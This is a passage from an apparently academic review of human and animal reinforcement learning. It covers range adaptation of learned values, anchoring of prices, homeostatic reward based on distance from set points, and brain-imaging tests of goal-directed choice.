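| D | C | 1 point, 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Rescaling does no harm within each pair, since A still beats B and C still beats D. It even helps with the small prizes, because it makes the two choices equally easy. A learner that applies the softmax rule to raw points, with β set so that it picks A over B 71% of the time, would pick C over D only about 52% of the time, because the difference in points is ten times smaller.

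Storing rescaled values becomes a problem when a learner has to choose between B and C. B yields more than three times as many points on average, but the learner has stored 0.25 for B and 0.75 for C. It should therefore choose C and lose points.

Bavard and colleagues ran eight versions of the experiment with 100 participants in each. During learning, people chose the better symbol 71% of the time in the 10-point pairs and 67% of the time in the 1-point pairs, which is close to what rescaling predicts. When B later appeared against C, they chose B only 42% of the time, whereas someone who had learned the raw averages should have chosen it more than half the time.

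A smaller study had already found the same pattern. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) studied 60 participants, using prizes of 1 and 0.1. In the test, people picked the better symbol from a small-prize pair, which paid 0.075 on average, in 71% of the choices that included it. They picked the worse symbol from a large-prize pair in only 41% of the choices that included it, although it paid 0.25 on average.

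People do not rescale completely, however. If a learner fully rescaled its values, the gap between C and B would equal the gap between C and D. A learner that picks the better symbol of a training pair about 70% of the time would then pick B over C about 30% of the time. People picked B 42% of the time, so they seem to have kept some record of how large the prizes were.

### Rival explanations

Dividing by the range is one way to make values relative. Another is divisive normalisation, an idea from research on perception, in which the learner divides each value by the sum of the values on offer. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (Bavard and Palminteri, 2023) varied the number of options as well as their values to distinguish between the two. When an option worth 50 is offered with one worth 14, divisive normalisation gives it a value of 50/64, or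 0.78. Adding an option worth 32 lowers that value to 50/96, or 0.52. Range adaptation gives the option worth 50 a value of 1 in both cases, because it is the best on offer.

People's choices were evidence against divisive normalisation and for range adaptation. But the range model needed an adjustment, because people valued the middle option of three almost as little as the worst. They also preferred an option worth 86, the best in a wide range, to one worth 50, the best in a narrow range, though full rescaling would have made them value the two equally.

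Molinaro and Collins offer a simpler explanation. They propose that people reward themselves for picking the best option available, and that they add this reward to the points:

mixed reward = ω × goal signal + (1 − ω) × points

The goal signal, weighted by ω, is 1 if the person got the best available outcome and 0 otherwise. When the best of three options is present, the signal for the middle one is always 0, so people should value it little.

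In the example with B and C, if 10 points count as 1 and winning the prize counts as reaching the goal, then with ω at 0.5, winning 1 point is worth 0.5 + 0.05, or 0.55. C wins 75% of the time, so its average value is 0.41, compared with 0.25 for B. C overtakes B once ω passes about 0.26, and Molinaro and Collins estimated an average ω of 0.56 from the data.

*A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* (2026) uses a different mixture, which combines each outcome's place in the range of the whole task with its place in the range of the current trial. With equal weights, a 1-point win over an option that paid nothing again comes to 0.55. We therefore can't tell from choices between B and C whether people value reaching a goal or have partly rescaled their rewards.

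Molinaro and Collins designed an experiment for which the accounts make different predictions. Fifty participants learned about two sets of three symbols, which were worth 14, 50 and 86 points on average in each set. On some trials they chose among all three symbols in a set. They also chose 20 times between the middle and low symbols of one set, and 20 times between the middle and high symbols of the other. Both middle symbols lie halfway along the same range, so they should have equal value under range adaptation. But the middle symbol that was paired with the low one was often the best option available, while the other never was.

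When the two middle symbols were paired, participants chose the one that had won more often 76% of the time. They estimated its value at 56 points and the other's at 39, although both averaged 50 and participants had seen the points for every option on every trial. A second sample of 55 people showed the same preference.

A defender of range adaptation can say that participants treated each pair as a separate context. The frequent winner would then be at the top of its range and the other middle symbol at the bottom of its own, so the two accounts again make the same prediction. Molinaro and Collins tried to rule this out in a further experiment with 50 people, in which the symbol that participants couldn't choose stayed on the screen along with its points. The preference remained, which weakens the defence but doesn't rule it out, because people may ignore an option they can't choose.

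The word "goal" also goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Molinaro and Collins neither measured nor changed what their participants were trying to do, and the signal in their model could equally represent the absence of regret. Experiments that give people abstract goals provide more direct evidence. The older data also don't settle whether the goal model describes people better than range adaptation does. In the study of 800 people, the goal model best described 34% of participants and range adaptation 19%, but in the 2018 study range adaptation was slightly ahead, with 52% to the goal model's 45%.

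Rats make the same mistake as people. Lachlan Ferguson, Magdalena Soukupova and colleagues trained both species on matched tasks, rewarding people with money and rats with food. According to Bordeaux Neurocampus' *Humans and Rats* (2026), both preferred the best option from a poor context to the worst option from a rich one, even when the former was objectively no better. The model that fitted both species compares each outcome with the average reward in its context. In the points example, B is 2.5 below its context's average of 5, and C is 0.25 above its context's average of 0.5. *Reference Point-Dependent Reinforcement Learning in Humans and Rats*, an earlier version of the study, notes some differences between the species. Still, the shared bias makes it less likely that the effect depends on a motive as sophisticated as wanting to do well in an experiment.

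People nevertheless have some control over how relative their learned values are. Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Human value learning and representation reflect rational adaptation to task demands*, varied whether participants expected to compare items across contexts later. Both groups had the same learning experience, but those who expected such comparisons learned values closer to absolute. Molinaro and Collins describe another experiment in which occasionally asking people how many points they expected from an option made their later choices less relative than asking how they felt about it.

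This makes relative values look more like a sensible way to save effort than a defect. Someone who will only ever choose between C and D doesn't need to know how they compare with B, and the difference between C and D is easier to learn on a scale that fits it. The mistake appears when an experimenter changes, without warning, which options are compared. Rats presumably don't anticipate the design of an experiment, so expectations probably adjust an existing bias.

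Neurons adapt in a similar way, but this need not distort choices. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) examines cells whose firing represents the value of an offer and adjusts so that their full range of activity covers the values currently available. If the brain simply compared the firing of these cells, an experimenter could produce almost any preference between two goods by changing one good's range of values. The study finds that the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation. Evidence for relative values therefore has to come from choices, not from relative coding in single cells.

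### Prices that follow an anchor

People's valuations of a bottle of wine or a minute of pain can depend on things unrelated to the outcome. Neither has an obvious exchange rate with money, unlike points that an experimenter pays for.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked business students whether they would buy various goods at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with numbers above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the rest, depending on the item. But the students were consistent about which goods were better, and nearly all would pay more for the finer of two wines. They seem to have known how the goods compared without knowing what any of them was worth in dollars.

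The size of the anchoring effect is in doubt. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only weak anchoring when they asked people to price ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named the payment they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a considerably weaker effect than the first study had. An arbitrary number can probably change the price people name, but the original figures are not a reliable estimate of how much.

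Vlaev and colleagues (2009), in *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering*, studied less arbitrary influences. Participants bid real money for relief from pain. Their bids depended strongly on how intense their recent pain had been and on how much money they had in hand, but not on their overall wealth. Since the participants had felt the pain they were pricing, unfamiliarity is a less convincing explanation here than for the wine.

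Prices differ from rewards, though, because naming a price requires a person to translate one good into another. That translation could be unstable even if the experience of pain or wine were stable. These experiments cast doubt on a fixed rate of exchange between money and other goods, which a single scale of reward would seem to provide.

### A changing body and a changing scale

The salt experiment is consistent with a stable reward function. The rule r(o, b) can stay the same throughout, with salt always bad for a rat that has enough sodium and always good for one that lacks it. A researcher can measure the rat's sodium and predict the reversal before it happens. The experiment does refute the theory that animals act only on stored values, and it shows that the taste of salt has no fixed reward independent of the rat's bodily state.

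One could treat the alternatives in the same way and write the reward as r(o, context), but this would be a strange sort of reward. Sodium depletion changes what salt does for the rat, whereas a point is worth the same whichever symbols are on the screen. An RL agent also adds up rewards from different situations, which makes sense only if a reward of 1 is worth the same in each. If winning 1 point and winning 10 points both count as a reward of 1, the agent maximises how often it does well relative to the options available, and it may earn fewer points as a result.

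The threat is limited because people rescale values only partly, and they do so less when they expect to compare options across contexts. They can evidently keep something like a common scale, at least for points. The prices people put on pain are more troubling, since even an auction with real money did not produce a stable exchange rate between pain and money.

These effects are evidence against the common practice of using the experimenter's points as the reward, because a model that uses them predicts that people who have learned the averages will choose B over C. The effects are compatible with learning from prediction errors, since they change only the reward that enters the delta rule.

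## Choice as movement toward desired states

Rats seek out salt when they lack it and avoid it otherwise. Juechems and Summerfield propose that much of human ambition works in a similar way. People have desired levels of savings, status or moral worth, just as the body has a desired level of hydration, and an outcome is rewarding if it brings them closer to those levels. The agent generates its own reward by comparing its distance from these desired levels, or set points, before and after an event.

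### From drives to distances

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that bodily needs produce drives, such as hunger and thirst, and that animals learn to repeat whatever reduces a drive. Drive reduction was the leading theory of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but it had trouble explaining why money and dinner bells become attractive although they don't reduce a drive themselves. It also had trouble explaining why animals prepare for needs that haven't arisen yet, even when doing so moves them away from the body's preferred state.

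Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, discuss an example of such preparation. Injecting a rat with alcohol lowers its body temperature. Experimenters gave rats a distinctive cue before each daily injection, and the drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

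Keramati and Gutkin's solution, homeostatic reinforcement learning, uses drive reduction as the reward in RL. The name refers to homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its internal state within narrow limits. In this model, a dinner bell gains value because it predicts food. Warming up at a cue that predicts cooling is worthwhile because it prevents a larger departure from normal temperature later, and simulated agents that could choose whether to respond to the cue learned to do so.

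### The arithmetic of needs

Let θᵢ be the present level of need i and θᵢ* its set point. The distance from the desired state, in Juechems and Summerfield's version, is

δ = (the sum over needs of |θᵢ − θᵢ*|^q)^(1/p)

and the reward for moving from one moment to the next is

R = δ(t) − δ(t+1)

Moving closer to the desired state is rewarding, and moving away from it is punishing. When p and q are both 2, δ is the straight-line distance. Suppose an animal is 6 units short of food and 2 units short of water, and eats four 2-unit portions of food.

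| | Food deficit | Water deficit | Distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 2 | 6.32 | |
| After the first portion | 4 | 2 | 4.47 | 1.85 |
| After the second | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.64 |
| After the third | 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.83 |
| After the fourth | 2 too much | 2 | 2.83 | −0.83 |

The same portion is worth less each time, and the fourth is unpleasant because it takes the animal past its set point. Earlier models that multiplied a food's reward by the animal's hunger can't produce this last result, because in them a larger meal is always better for an animal that is at all hungry.

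The returns diminish because the animal is also thirsty. As the food deficit shrinks, the water deficit, which food cannot reduce, makes up more of the remaining distance. If the animal had no water deficit, the distance would fall from 6 to 4 to 2 to 0, and each of the three portions would be worth 2. Juechems and Summerfield count it as a strength that diminishing returns follow from the mere existence of other unmet needs. But with equal exponents, an animal with no other needs would enjoy its last mouthful as much as its first, which is hard to believe. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this by making the inner exponent larger than the outer one. With q = 4 and p = 2, the three portions are worth 20, 12 and 4 even if food is the only need.

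The model also predicts a preference for balance. An animal that is 4 units short of both food and water starts at a distance of 5.66. One unit of each brings it to 4.24, a reward of 1.41, while two units of food bring it only to 4.47, a reward of 1.18. If both exponents are 1, the animal is indifferent between the two options, and if they are equal and below 1, it prefers two units of the same thing.

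In support, Juechems and Summerfield cite early conditioning experiments in which a cue for both food and water became more attractive than a cue for only one of them. They also cite evidence that shoppers like to compromise. A shopper torn between a good, expensive product and a poor, cheap one tends to choose the good one once an even better and more expensive product is added. Both findings fit the model, but economists have long assumed that people prefer mixed bundles, so they are weak evidence for set points over ordinary theories of consumer choice.

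Competition between needs is more distinctive. If the animal's water deficit were 6 rather than 2, its first portion of food would be worth 1.27 rather than 1.85. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and that calcium shortage reduces appetite for phosphorus.

Their model also predicts that the animal in the table will be cautious, because a guaranteed portion of 2 is worth 1.85 to it, while an even chance of 4 or nothing is worth 1.75 on average. Birds, however, take more risks when foraging at dusk if they haven't yet stored enough energy to survive a cold night. Juechems and Summerfield use this example too, and treat the necessary store as a set point. But the exponents that make an animal cautious when it is short of food also make it cautious at dusk. To predict the birds' risk-taking, a modeller has to make p larger than q or add a penalty for missing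 the set point. The model can therefore fit either attitude to risk, but it predicts neither until someone chooses the exponents.

### Why rewards add up to distance

The rewards in the table's first three rows of eating sum to 4.32, which is the starting distance of 6.32 minus the final distance of 2. This always happens, because each intermediate distance appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign:

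(δ₀ − δ₁) + (δ₁ − δ₂) + … + (δ₍T−1₎ − δ_T) = δ₀ − δ_T

Without discounting, then, an animal's total reward doesn't depend on the route it takes to its set point. An animal that nearly died of thirst on the way would collect the same total as one that drank at once.

Discounting changes this. Apply the discount factor γ to the rewards and collect the terms for each distance. For an agent that reaches its set point and stays there, the result is

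total discounted reward = δ₀ − (1 − γ)(δ₁ + γδ₂ + γ²δ₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting distance, δ₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so it can increase the total only by reducing the sum in the second bracket, which is the discounted future distance. Maximising reward is therefore the same objective as staying close to the set points.

Suppose two animals start at a distance of 6 and reach 0 in two steps, one through 2 and the other through 9. Both collect a total reward of 6 without discounting. With γ = 0.9, the first collects 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8, and the second collects −3 + 0.9 × 9 = 5.1.

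Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable, which would explain why they prefer sooner rewards. The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends on defining reward as a change in distance from the set point. If the agent received a reward of −δ at every moment, where δ is that distance, it would prefer the direct route even without discounting, because it would be penalised for each moment spent far from the set point. In the model, discounting is compatible with stability, but it is necessary only if the brain rewards progress rather than penalising distance.

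The two kinds of reward are closely related. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* connects the homeostatic reward with reward shaping, a technique in which engineers add a bonus for progress that can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The connection appears when R is split in two:

R = (δ(t) − γδ(t+1)) − (1 − γ)δ(t+1)

The first part is a shaping bonus. The second is a small penalty for the remaining distance, and it alone determines which policy is best.

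### A reward function for RL

Juechems and Summerfield present their account as an alternative to the view that people maximise reward, describing a process that "optimises over states, rather than rewards". The contrast is less sharp in the equations, where R replaces r in the delta rule. Keramati and Gutkin designed the model to work this way, and any standard RL algorithm can use their reward.

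*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) reaches the same result from a more general problem, in which an agent tries to keep an accumulating quantity close to a target. The reward that turns this problem into ordinary RL is the same one Keramati and Gutkin had proposed. The agent's state has to include the accumulating quantity, so a homeostatic learner must know how thirsty it is as well as where it is.

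A more radical version would do without reward altogether. A thermostat compares the temperature with its setting and switches on the heating when it is too cold, without learning that warmth is valuable. Juechems and Summerfield mention that honeybees may find their way home similarly. According to a prominent theory, a honeybee stores a snapshot of the surroundings of its home and returns by moving so that its view matches the snapshot more and more closely. Keramati and Gutkin contrast their model with theories of this type, in which reward plays no role.

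The proposal has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker one rejects the claim that rewards come from outside the agent, but keeps the updating of values and gives the agent a definite reward function. The stronger one, modelled on the thermostat and the bee, also removes the updating. Juechems and Summerfield's mathematics describes the weaker version, though some of their rhetoric suits the stronger. Both kinds of agent head for the set point, so an observer who watched only well-practised behaviour would have difficulty telling them apart. They behave differently while still learning how to reach the set point.

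### Extending the model to human goals

Keramati and Gutkin applied their equations to variables such as temperature and blood glucose. They limited the theory to rewards that have a regulatory system in the body, and called extending it to social rewards and novelty a key challenge. Juechems and Summerfield address this challenge by adding dimensions such as financial stability, moral worth and professional status. A person who has kept all of these in balance would have what people ordinarily call wellbeing.

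The extra dimensions bring two further assumptions. First, the internal state changes by itself, as when thirst or credit card debt grows if ignored. Second, the person has to learn how events affect the internal state. Nobody is born knowing how a promotion will affect their standing, and people can be unsure whether they are tired or unhappy.

Set points can also move. If the set point for earnings is a running average of past earnings, the same salary can be a gain to one person and a loss to another. This would let the model explain some of the context effects found in bandit tasks, but a modeller who chooses both the dimensions and the set points after seeing the behaviour can fit nearly any behaviour.

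Another difficulty is that reward depends on the units used to measure each need. If someone is 4 units short of both money and friendship, a small gain of either is equally rewarding. If money is instead measured in units half the size, the money deficit becomes 8. With both exponents at 2, the same small gain in money is then worth four times as much as the same gain in friendship, although nothing about the person has changed. Using the model therefore requires deciding how many dollars of debt are as far from the desired state as one lost friend.

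For bodily needs, evolution could have determined the exponents and set points, and Keramati and Gutkin treat them as products of natural selection. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* cites an argument that the form of the drive function fits the probability of survival. An experimenter could in principle find out how dangerous a given level of dehydration is without observing what the animal chooses, but there is no similar independent check for friendship or moral worth.

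The extension also brings back the single number that Juechems and Summerfield criticized in RL. Their map of the internal state keeps needs separate, which a standard model does not, but δ combines them all and R is one quantity. An agent that learns from R has converted dollars and friends to a common scale.

### The student who becomes a lawyer

Juechems and Summerfield's best-known example is a high school student choosing a career. A model-based RL agent in her position would imagine the futures open to her, estimate the reward in each, and pick the most rewarding. The number of futures grows very quickly. Three options at each of ten decisions give 59,049 sequences, even ignoring chance. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that the student first adopts the goal of becoming a lawyer, then takes actions that reduce her distance from it. She needs to get into law school, which requires good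 exam results, so she stays in tonight to study rather than seeing her friends.

This is much closer to how people talk about their careers. In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) also argue that reasoning backwards from a goal takes less computation than projecting every available action forwards. How much computation this saves depends on the goal. Few routes lead to a legal career, and nearly all of them pass through an exam. So many routes lead to being happy or rich that working backwards would help a student with either goal much less.

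RL can also describe a student who has adopted a goal. Suppose she receives a reward of 1 for becoming a lawyer and 0 for everything else. With γ at 0.9, a state three steps from the goal has a value of 0.73 and a state two steps away has a value of 0.81, so choosing the state with the higher value means choosing the one closer to the goal. An RL planner with this reward function could also work backwards from the goal. The problem is manageable because the student has stopped considering other careers.

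She also can't just do whatever reduces her distance most at each moment. Law school will empty her savings and leave her less time for friends, so if financial stability and friendship are among her set points, the first steps towards the law take her further from where she wants to be overall. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* offers fever as a bodily parallel, since it moves temperature away from its set point while helping to clear an infection. An agent accepts such a detour only if it can foresee the benefit through planning or has a stored value for the detour from past learning, and RL provides both.

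The student does the most work before any of this, when she picks the goal. To prefer law to medicine for good reasons, she has to compare what the two lives would be like, which is the kind of long-range evaluation the example was supposed to show she could avoid. She may need less of it, since roughly comparing a dozen careers is far easier than comparing thousands of detailed life histories. But a rough comparison may lead her to choose badly, for instance by overlooking how much she would dislike the years of training.

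O'Reilly and colleagues build their theory around this division of labour. In the goal selection phase, people weigh costs and benefits very carefully. Once they have engaged a goal, they find reward mainly in progress towards it and largely stop asking whether it was worth having. O'Reilly and colleagues use this to explain why people put off starting a task that they don't mind doing once they have begun, and why airline passengers will happily spend hours on solitaire. They argue that this arrangement is sensible because an agent that reconsidered every decision at each step would get little done.

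Juechems and Summerfield draw their motivating evidence partly from everyday life, including the first author's, and they acknowledge the danger of calling anything that drives behaviour a goal. Still, the theory fits their observation that people will finish a task even when they know that the outcome is a net loss, which a plain reward maximiser does not do.

O'Reilly and colleagues also suggest that an active goal probably reaches no further ahead than a few hours or days. If so, "become a lawyer" can't guide the student's evening directly. She has to turn it into nearer goals, such as finishing a chapter, and she has to select each of those too.

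### Sweet water and full stomachs

Hull's theory lost favour largely because animals worked for things that met no need. *Responsiveness and Reliability of a Sipping Device to Measure Motivation* recounts that Sheffield, Roby and Campbell showed that saccharin is rewarding even though it has virtually no nutritional value. In a later experiment, rats pressed a bar for saccharin at similar rates whether or not they had been deprived of food.

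Keramati and Gutkin reply that an animal can't wait for digestion before it learns, so it estimates a food's effect from the taste. Saccharin is rewarding because sweetness normally means sugar, so the animal overestimates how much good it will do. The same assumption explains why thirsty animals in one experiment learned to peck a key for water when it arrived in the mouth but not when it went directly into the stomach, although the same amount satisfied them either way.

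Later evidence supports part of this reply. *Parallels and Overlap* reports that animals prefer sugar to equally sweet saccharin and work harder for it. Mice that cannot taste sweetness still come to prefer sugar, though more slowly. Sweetness seems to serve as a first estimate that the body then checks. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* reports that rehydration can produce robust learning without the sensations of drinking, and that this learning requires dopamine neurons. This contradicts the idea that water must pass through the mouth to be rewarding, but it supports the broader claim that meeting a need is rewarding.

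The reply works less well for animals that aren't hungry. In the model, a rat at its set point should have no use for sugar, even if it mistakes saccharin for sugar, and any further food is a small punishment. SSIB's *Ingestive Classics* describes rats that had unlimited access to a complete diet but still developed a 96% preference for a flavour paired with infusions of carbohydrate into the stomach. A defender can say that even these rats got hungry between meals, but it is harder to say this of dogs that received their full daily calories through a vein, kept eating their normal meals, and became obese. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* includes these dogs among the reasons psychologists gave up drive theories.

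To allow for eating without need, Keramati and Gutkin add a term T to the reward for very palatable food:

R = δ(t) − δ(t+1) + T

If the drive for food is the square of the deficit and each portion contains K units, adding T to the reward for each portion has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). With portions of 2 units and a T of 8, the animal behaves as though its set point were 2 units higher. This reproduces overeating, but T is a reward that doesn't bring the animal closer to its set point, and the theory doesn't explain where it comes from, so the original paradox remains on a smaller scale.

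Experiments with electrodes in the hypothalamus were even more damaging to Hull's theory. Stimulation at some sites made rats start eating, and the rats would also work to turn the same stimulation on. If the current increased hunger, it moved the rats further from their set point, so both Hull's theory and the homeostatic model imply that they should have avoided it. Incentive theorists concluded that hunger makes food more attractive rather than driving the animal to escape an unpleasant state. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* supports them with experiments in which stimulating mice's hunger neurons before a meal made the mice prefer the food that followed. The homeostatic model can explain that preference, because it makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal, but it has no good explanation for why the rats worked to turn on the current.

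Juechems and Summerfield accept that "liking" alone drives some behaviour, and that people also repeat what has been pleasant or successful before. Their examples are buying shoes on impulse, taking another bite of dessert when full, and staying on at a party after doing one's social duty. They claim that psychologists have overlooked the pursuit of desired states, which can occur alongside ordinary reward learning.

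### Whether money has a set point

Many people who become rich keep trying to get richer, and Juechems and Summerfield admit that a set point for wealth sounds odd. They offer two pieces of evidence that such set points exist. In a well-known study, taxi drivers tended to go home once they had earned a fixed amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. People also mentally divide their money into separate budgets, and they spend a windfall in one budget freely rather than move it to another.

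Neither the taxi driver's income target nor mental budgets show that the desire for wealth has a limit. The driver's target is for one day's takings, and the count starts again the next morning. Mental budgets suggest that people have several financial goals, but a person can have a budget for holidays and still want as much money as possible.

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life, with options from $10,000 to $100 billion. According to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, fewer than a quarter chose the highest amount, and most thought $10 million or less would be enough.

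This is better evidence that most people can name a limit, though naming one in a survey doesn't commit them to it, and those who reach it may revise it. The size of the answers is also a problem for the model. With both exponents at 2, the reward for a small gain in any need is proportional to the deficit in that need. In the table's opening state, a little food is worth three times as much as a little water, because the deficits are 6 and 2. Someone with $50,000 and a set point of $10 million has such a large money deficit that, under the model, they should neglect nearly everything else to reduce it, unless the money dimension is heavily compressed.

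The explanation in Keramati and Gutkin's original model is simpler. Money needs no set point because people learn to value it for what it predicts, as they learn to value a dinner bell. A person could then want more money indefinitely because it can always help reduce some other deficit. This explanation gives up the idea that wealth is a goal in its own right, which is a small loss for the theory.

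### Explaining goals by reward and reward by goals

In ordinary RL, a person adopts the goal of becoming a lawyer because they expect a lawyer's life to be rewarding, whereas in Juechems and Summerfield's account, progress towards becoming a lawyer is rewarding because the person has adopted that goal. Taken together, these statements explain neither the goal nor the reward, and Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that their own argument "becomes circular".

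The body's set point for hydration is innate, and a physiologist can measure it without knowing what the animal finds rewarding, so using it to explain thirst isn't circular. Keramati and Gutkin consider this the main philosophical advantage of their theory. The behaviourists' claim that animals seek reward was circular because they defined reward as whatever animals seek, whereas physiological stability can be observed. Extending the theory to careers and moral worth keeps the equations but loses this advantage, since the usual evidence that someone has a set point for status is that they work to raise their status.

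Even if a goal is arbitrary in origin, the model can make testable predictions once a person has it. If a researcher assigns the goal or asks about it beforehand, the model predicts which outcomes will be rewarding and how their value will change as the person gets closer to the goal. Experiments in which people have to keep two assets in balance use this strategy. They can test whether progress towards a known goal acts as a reward, but they can't show why someone has a particular goal, such as becoming a lawyer.

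Juechems and Summerfield suggest that some goals arise as means to simpler ones, and that others come from friends or advertising. Tracing goals back through simpler ones to bodily needs would avoid the circle, but the theory would then look much like the evolutionary reply to their own paradox. They ultimately acknowledge that "we do not know how goals are computed". They think the process is probably arbitrary in part and otherwise tied to a person's sense of identity. The theory thus replaces the question of who writes the reward function with that of who sets the set points, which is still open for everything beyond the body's needs.

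## Tests of the desired-state account in humans

Giving people a goal is not enough to test the desired-state account. Experimenters usually pay people for reaching the goal, so someone who only wants the money will pursue the goal too.

### Lions and elephants

Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues (2019), in *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, ran the experiment that follows the theory most closely. Participants in a brain scanner managed a virtual zoo that started empty. On each trial they chose between offers of varying numbers of lions and elephants, while a countdown showed how long the zoo had left. Their pay depended on the smaller of the two tallies, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. The two species stood in for needs such as food and water, which an animal can't trade off against each other indefinitely.

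According to Juechems and Summerfield, the gap between the tallies and the difference between the offers both predicted whether participants added to the smaller tally. Participants gave the two roughly equal weight. The homeostatic model reproduces this pattern when its exponents take intermediate values.

But someone who understood the payment rule and cared only about money would behave much the same way. In a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants, only another lion raises the pay. The size of the offers would also matter to this person. Suppose the zoo has 5 lions and 6 elephants, and the choice is between 1 lion and 4 elephants. Taking the lion immediately raises the smaller tally to 6. Taking the elephants leaves it at 5, but the zoo then has 15 animals instead of 12 and may earn more in the end if there is time to collect lions later.

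The countdown could help separate the two motives. A person interested only in money should accept an unbalanced zoo early on, when there is time to correct it, but not on the last trial. Someone who wants balance for its own sake should give up money to keep the tallies equal from the start. The overall weights on offers and imbalance can't be used to tell these motives apart.

The brain scans might seem to support the account better. Juechems and colleagues found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tracked how much a choice corrected the imbalance, rather than the total amount received. Activity in a neighbouring region, the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, tracked the size of the imbalance. Juechems's doctoral thesis, *Constructing value in the medial prefrontal cortex*, adds that cingulate activity reflected how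 likely participants were to act on the imbalance.

Juechems and Summerfield stress that the vmPFC signal did not depend on the total number of animals or, therefore, on the overall financial return. The signal could still have reflected how much the latest choice added to that return. The table shows three possible choices for a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants.

| Animals added | New tallies | Change in pay | Reduction in imbalance |
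|---|---|---|---|
| 3 lions | 5 lions, 6 elephants | +3 | 3 |
| 6 lions | 8 lions, 6 elephants | +4 | 2 |
| 3 elephants | 2 lions, 9 elephants | 0 | −3 |

Adding 3 lions both redresses the imbalance and earns participants more, so only choices that overshoot or worsen the imbalance can distinguish the two goals. Juechems and Summerfield call the evidence preliminary because both animals were ultimately worth money.

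### Keeping count of winnings

An earlier experiment is more informative because participants had no financial reason to track their running total. Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues (2017), in *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Encodes a Latent Estimate of Cumulative Reward*, had people accept or reject a series of monetary gambles. A prominent cue divided the series into episodes but had no bearing on the gambles, which were independent of one another. To earn the most on average, participants only had to accept every gamble with a positive expected value. The experimenters did not display the running total, or ask or pay anyone to remember it.

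Participants nevertheless became substantially more risk-averse as their winnings within an episode grew, and vmPFC activity tracked the growing total. This behaviour departs from maximising expected money. It also suggests that people keep a record of their present state, which the desired-state account requires and a simple delta-rule learner lacks.

The homeostatic model can produce the growing caution. With a food deficit of 6, the hungry animal in the earlier example prefers a guaranteed 2 units of food to an even chance of 4 or nothing by only 0.10. Once the deficit has shrunk to 4, it prefers the guaranteed portion by 0.41. If winnings bring a gambler closer to a financial set point in the same way, the gambler should become more cautious.

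However, nobody gave these participants a target, and the experiment doesn't show that they had one. Juechems and colleagues modelled the participants' behaviour without a set point, by letting each reward adjust the function that turns the value of a gamble into a choice. They suggest that people evolved to avoid large swings in their resources so that they would stay above the level they need to survive.

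The result also fits poorly with the "house money" effect, which Juechems and Summerfield cite in their favour and in which people are careless with unexpected gains. If this carelessness extended to gambling, participants should have taken more risks as they won. To count both findings as support, a theory needs to predict when winnings will make people careful and when they will make them careless.

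### Gambling toward a target

Kolling, Wittmann and Rushworth (2014), in *Multiple Neural Mechanisms of Decision Making and Their Competition under Changing Risk*, gave people an explicit target in a game modelled on animals foraging as night approaches. Eighteen people played 24 blocks of eight gambles, choosing each time between a smaller, likelier prize and a larger, less likely one. They kept a block's points only if they reached its target. The same eight gambles appeared in every block in a new order, so Kolling and colleagues could compare how people treated the same gamble in different circumstances.

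They called the need to gamble "risk pressure":

risk pressure = (target − points already earned) / gambles remaining

Someone who is 120 points short with three gambles left needs an average of 40 points from each. Participants generally preferred the safer option, which had the higher expected value in six of the eight gambles. But they chose the riskier option more often as this required average, called risk pressure, rose, even after controlling for the difference in value between the options (t(17) = 6.88, p < 0.001).

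The payment rule made this profitable. Suppose a player is 60 points short with one gamble left, and can choose between a safer option with an 80% chance of 40 points and a riskier one with a 40% chance of 70. The safer option is worth more on average, 32 points against 28, but it can't reach the target, so a player who chooses it loses everything. An RL agent would learn to take the riskier option if its state included the points still needed and the gambles left. Kolling and colleagues calculated how much people ought to adjust by finding the policy with the highest expected earnings, counting any total below the target as zero. Compared with that policy, participants were slightly too cautious.

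Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex tracked risk pressure separately from the earnings a participant could expect at the end of the block. It rose with risk pressure when people chose the safer option and fell when they chose the riskier one. Juechems and Summerfield interpret such activity as a signal of a person's position relative to a goal. That may be right, but anyone planning to maximise earnings in this game also has to know how far away the target is.

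Gambles made after a player has reached the target could be more revealing. Extra points still counted, so a player who wanted money should have kept choosing the option with the higher expected value. If the target were the player's set point, further points would be worthless or even unwelcome. Kolling and colleagues found that the gambles' values influenced choices on trials where the target called for little or no adjustment. This suggests that people wanted points as well as the target, although those trials included some from blocks where they had not already reached it.

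### Taxi drivers and shoppers

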